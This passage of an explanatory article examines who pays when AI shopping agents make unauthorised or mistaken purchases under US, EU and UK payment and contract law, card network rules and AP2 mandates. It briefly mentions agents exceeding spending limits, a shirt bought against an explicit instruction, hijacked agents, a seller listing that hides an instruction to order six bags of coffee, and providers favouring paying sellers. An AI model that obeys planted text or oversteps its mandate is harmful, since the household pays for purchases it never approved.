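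Both regulations let the household end this exposure by telling the issuer that the agent may no longer pay. Cancelling a token in the agent's app may not count as telling the issuer, so the household should also contact the issuer directly. For a credit card, it can do so by phone, in writing or in person.

When an agent is hijacked, who pays may depend on whether the payment counts as unauthorised. Under both regulations, it does if a criminal obtained the card or other access device from the consumer through fraud. But in November, Citi changed its online terms to treat everything an outside agent does with a customer's account access as the customer's own act, even after a hack, as 송 reported in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026). JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens had already made similar changes. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars agreements that waive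 consumers' rights under it, so such a term can't by itself decide who is liable, though it may discourage customers from claiming.

*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi already prohibited outside agents from logging in or making transactions on its platforms. Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise. These restrictions apply to agents that log in to a bank account, not to agents that pay with a restricted card token.

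Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports a security executive's advice to give the agent a separate checking account with a small balance. This caps the loss, but the agent's purchases then fall under debit rules, which protect the household less than credit rules do. A credit card with a low limit enforced by the issuer would cap the loss and keep the stronger protections.

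### When the shop delivers what the agent ordered

In the dishwasher tablet case, the agent had permission to spend $20, and the shop sent what the agent ordered. The household has to undo the sale to get its money back, so contract law matters more than payment law.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond without a person reviewing it. Under the Act, a shop's software and a household's agent can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, as the Consumer Bankers Association quotes it. The household therefore can't get out of a purchase just because nobody at home reviewed the order.

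Under Section 10 of the Act, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can undo the result if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used them. For example, someone who typed 11 bags instead of 1 into a shop's ordering assistant could use this rule if the assistant never showed them the order to check.

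The rule fits the tablets badly, because the household's own agent made the mistake, not a person. Section 10 leaves most other errors to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely helps a buyer if the seller had no reason to know about the error. The section also covers errors in sending a record between the parties. If they agreed on a procedure to detect such errors, and one party skips a check that would have found one, the other can avoid the result. A shop that agreed to check baskets against a mandate but didn't might lose a dispute this way, though it's uncertain whether a wrong choice of product counts as an error in transmission.

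A credit card gives the household two more ways to object. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* (2018) counts a charge as a billing error if the consumer didn't accept the goods or the shop didn't deliver them as agreed. According to the CFPB, the customer doesn't have to complain to the shop first. The tablets arrived as ordered, so the household would have to argue that it didn't accept them. That argument is weak if it has opened the box and uncertain even if it hasn't.

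The household can also make most of the same claims against the issuer as against the shop, but it must first try in good faith to settle with the shop. The purchase must generally exceed $50 and have taken place in the customer's state or within 100 miles of their address. State law decides where an online purchase took place. The tablets, the $30 bottle and a normal $42 coffee order are too small to qualify.

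Those claims matter most for the manipulated listing. The household may have a claim for misrepresentation if the seller invented a safety hazard or falsely claimed to have 100,000 customers, but not if honest wording happened to suit the agent's model. Regulation Z's comments also treat a transaction started through fraud as unauthorised. That might cover a seller whose product description hides an instruction to order six bags of coffee, although this seller, unlike a fake shop that sends nothing, can argue that the household benefited because it received the coffee.

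For most wrong purchases in the US, the household depends on the shop's returns policy. No general federal law lets people return online purchases just because they changed their minds.

### Authentication and withdrawal in the EU and UK

In the EU and UK, a customer who pays online usually has to pass strong customer authentication. This requires two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The bank must also tie the approval to a specific amount and recipient.

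Standing spending authority fits these authentication rules badly, because a fingerprint that approves €42 to one coffee shop can't approve a future payment whose amount and shop are still unknown. If the agent can complete a check alone, such as by entering a one-time code, the check is also little evidence that the customer approved the payment. The rules exempt some payments from authentication, including many online payments of up to €30, but the bank must ask for it again after several exempt payments.

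Another option is the merchant-initiated payment, in which the customer authenticates once, when giving a shop permission to charge, and the shop starts later payments without them. This suits a subscription, where the shop decides when to charge, better than a shopping agent, which chooses the shop and the time on the customer's behalf. Calling each of the agent's purchases merchant-initiated just to avoid authentication would be hard to defend.

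Refunds would also depend on who started the payment. If the merchant started it, the customer has eight weeks to ask the bank for a refund, provided the original permission didn't give the exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. A household whose usual €42 coffee order cost €58 might qualify. If its own agent had placed the order, this right wouldn't normally apply.

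If a payment is unauthorised, the bank must generally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to pay up to €50 (£35 in the UK), and more only in cases such as fraud or gross negligence. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, the customer normally pays nothing unless they acted fraudulently. The bank can't rely only on a record showing that somebody used the payment method correctly.

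This gives the household a stronger case over the oversized coffee order than it would have in the US. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the household consented to at most 60. The bank might reply that the household let the agent appear to have wider authority, or was grossly negligent in handing over its credentials. The household's case is strongest if it used a token that was supposed to enforce the limit.

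The largest difference from the US is the EU right to withdraw from a distance sale. A consumer who buys goods online usually has 14 days after delivery to cancel without giving a reason. The shop must refund the price and standard delivery, and the consumer usually pays the return postage. Since 19 June 2026, shops have also had to offer an online withdrawal function.

This right covers a wrong choice as well as a faulty product, so the household can return an unopened box of dishwasher tablets without proving anything about its agent. Opened coffee is worth much less, and the shop may deduct the lost value from the refund. Return postage also limits the benefit. If returning a €30 bottle costs €6, buying the same bottle for €18 elsewhere saves the household only €6.

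None of the reforms under way had replaced these rules by late 2026. EU negotiators agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, but most of it applies only after a long transition. The Commission's original proposal would have given payers the same refund rights for merchant-initiated payments as for direct debits. In the UK, the Treasury's February 2026 plan for payments listed strong customer authentication and agents' payments as areas for reform. In mid-2026, The Payments Association expected a response to the Treasury's consultation in the last quarter of the year and policy statements from the Financial Conduct Authority in 2027 and 2028. The Competition and Markets Authority has confirmed that existing consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system makes a decision.

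### What the card networks add

The networks' rules often matter more to a customer than the law, because they decide which chargebacks a bank can pass on to a merchant. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that these rules already cover fraud, processing errors, counterfeit goods, cancelled transactions and failure to deliver, but its list doesn't include poor judgement by the buyer.

Visa plans to apply its two usual tests, which are whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. The thief's purchase clearly fails the first. The tablets are harder to judge, because the household intended to buy detergent but not this detergent. The household has little to dispute under either test with the $30 bottle, because it wanted laundry liquid and the shop supplied it. The changes to tokens and data collection that Forestell described to Ortutay and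 Sweet are meant to reduce errors, but they don't commit Visa to paying for them.

American Express goes further with its purchase protection for agents' errors. Kiplinger calls it the only credit card provider that protects against incorrect AI purchases, but doesn't list the conditions. The household should check which agents and cards are covered, how soon it must claim, what it has to prove and, most importantly, what counts as an error. Tablets bought instead of laundry liquid would count under almost any definition, but a bottle that cost $12 too much might not. American Express can offer this protection more easily than Visa because it is often both the network and the issuer, so it doesn't have to persuade thousands of banks to share the cost.

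The Consumer Bankers Association thinks lower prices may lead agents to use newer payment systems that lack these protections. A household whose agent saved 50 cents on a $42 order this way could lose its right to a chargeback.

### What a signed record can prove

AP2's signed mandates and receipts can help establish what happened. For the $95 coffee order, the payment mandate would show the $60 maximum, and the receipts would show that the $95 payment went through. The household could then identify which company should have checked the amount.

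A mandate could also weaken a shop's claim of apparent authority. A shop that sees only a valid token can reasonably assume that the agent may buy what it orders, but that assumption is harder to defend if the shop has received a list of two permitted products and sells the agent something else, such as a bottle of gin. But a shop that checks the mandate and follows its conditions has better evidence if the purchase is disputed.

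The records can also count against the household. If the household signed a mandate that contained the wrong product code, its signature is evidence that it agreed to buy the tablets.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by Aashis Luitel, describes a gap between companies' records. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a valid order, the AI provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be correct, but none connects the charge to the task. The agent may have used an access token that the user approved weeks earlier for a different purpose. Luitel proposes that the provider sign a record linking the user, the agent and the limits of each task, and that the companies involved check this record before each action.

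The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also have NIST, the US standards agency, identify or develop ways to verify what a user delegated. Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

Even a complete chain would only show what happened. AP2 has no rule such as "the wallet company pays if it approves more than the maximum", so one has to come from a law, a network rule or a contract. Two companies could agree on every entry in the record and still disagree about who owes the household the $35 by which the coffee order exceeded its limit.

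### The best case for each party

The household's claim is strongest when it set a clear limit and the agent ignored it. The claim is weaker if the instruction was just "get detergent", since the agent then had to guess. The household can't inspect the model, run hundreds of test purchases or negotiate the provider's terms. Legal action makes little sense for a $12 loss. Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium doubted that many consumers would bring small claims against AI providers, whose terms often require arbitration and restrict class actions.

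The AI provider can reply that the user wrote the instruction, chose the limits and benefits from the time saved. If the provider had to refund every purchase a user regretted, some people would order freely and blame the agent. The provider might then raise its prices or ask for approval so often that delegation became pointless. It also can't verify every claim in every listing. The Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards and Meta, the maker of Muse, have proposed an industry framework for liability. According to FS Vector's *Agentic Payments*, the framework considers how mandates and tokens can define an agent's authority. That should help with the $95 order, but the user would probably still have to pay for a bad purchase within the agent's authority.

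The merchant has a good argument for not paying in three of the four cases. It received a valid order, sent the right goods and never saw the household's conversation with the agent. A chargeback could cost it the goods and the shipping as well as the sale. It loses that argument if its listing deceived the agent or it ignored a mandate it had agreed to check. Merchants are unsure about their liability. In The Payments Association's survey, 41% were very confident in the rules on liability for agents' purchases, and 25% put liability and chargebacks among their top three concerns.

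The bank knows the amount and the shop but not what the household asked for, and it didn't choose the agent. The household will still call the bank when something goes wrong. If agents greatly increase the number of purchases, disputes will increase too. But banks earn fees on card payments, and those fees help to pay for customer protection. A bank that collects them on an agent's purchases can't easily argue that it should bear none of the risk.

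At the Clearing House conference in November, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. That rule would reverse the likely result for the $95 order under current US law. It would be harder to apply when the instruction was vague, because somebody would first have to decide what the instruction meant.

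### Settling the allocation in advance

Wagman argues that the industry should decide who pays before disputes arise, for example by asking which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The card industry set a precedent with chip cards by making whichever party hadn't adopted them bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave banks and merchants a strong reason to upgrade.

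Under this test, the issuer or the wallet company would usually pay for the thief's $140 purchase, since they control the token's security. Whoever promised to enforce the $60 limit would pay for the excess coffee. The AI provider would pay for the tablets if the household had clearly asked for laundry liquid, and the household would pay if it hadn't. A dishonest seller would pay for the $30 bottle. If the seller had disappeared, the marketplace that hosted the listing might have to pay, because it can remove the listing for everyone at once.

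The test is harder to apply in practice, because both the wallet company and the AI provider could have blocked the coffee order, and each would say the other could have done so more cheaply. But even an imperfect rule would let companies price the risk, and Wagman expects a clear allocation of liability to create an insurance market. In the earlier example, 100,000 households together lost $60,000 a month to an overpriced detergent. A provider that had to refund them could cover the cost by charging each household 60 cents a month, and would save money by fixing the fault.

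There is more disagreement about who should write the rule. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests private network rules covering AI developers, merchants and banks, and only a small minority at its symposium wanted new legislation. Wagman thinks private standards work well for identity and payment messages but badly for liability, because every company negotiating them would prefer someone else to pay.

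The history of card payments partly supports the banks. The networks wanted people to trust cards, so they promised zero liability even though the law allowed banks to charge customers $50 or more. AI providers have a similar reason to promise refunds while shoppers remain wary. But that reason is strongest for obvious failures such as theft. A household that never discovers it overpaid by $12 won't stop using the agent, so competition gives the provider little reason to repay it.

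The symposium also considered a dispute system modelled on the one for credit reports. A household could demand the data behind its agent's choice, and the provider would have to investigate and correct any error. This might reveal why the agent chose the $30 bottle, but it would be slow, and the investigation could easily cost more than the detergent.

### When the seller pays the agent's provider

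Human agents generally owe a duty of loyalty to the person they act for. An estate agent who represents a buyer but also takes money from someone else normally has to disclose the payment and get the buyer's consent. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that it's unclear whether AI tools count as agents in this legal sense. If they don't, a provider may be free to put a seller's payments ahead of the user's interests.

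Wagman argues for an enforceable duty of loyalty because a provider that merchants pay through fees, advertising or paid placements has a conflict of interest the user can't see. At the 4% fee Instant Checkout charged merchants, a provider would earn $1.20 from the $30 bottle and 72 cents from the $18 one, so it would gain 48 cents from a choice that cost the household an extra $12. A larger commission from one shop could also influence which shops the agent considered.

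Financial regulators have dealt with similar conflicts among brokers and advisers by requiring disclosure and, in some cases, a duty to act in the customer's best interest. Wagman wants standards for whose interests an agent serves and how its provider discloses paid influence, along with independent checks on whether the agent follows the user's mandate. Disclosure alone would be weak protection under standing spending authority, because nobody may be looking when the agent picks a sponsored product, and a line in the terms of service won't help anyone compare it with the alternatives.

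One proposal from the symposium would ban AI providers from taking money to buy only from particular merchants, much as US law bans kickbacks for referrals in many home purchases. Existing law may already cover the worst cases, because the Federal Trade Commission could treat a provider that secretly favors a seller as deceptive.

A duty of loyalty wouldn't make the agent competent. Even if a provider took no money from sellers and was perfectly loyal, a false listing could still fool its agent, and the household would overpay. To distinguish disloyalty from incompetence, an auditor could run the same requests with the commission set at 0% and at 4%, keeping the products and prices unchanged. If the agent chose the $30 bottle more often at 4%, the provider would need to explain the difference.
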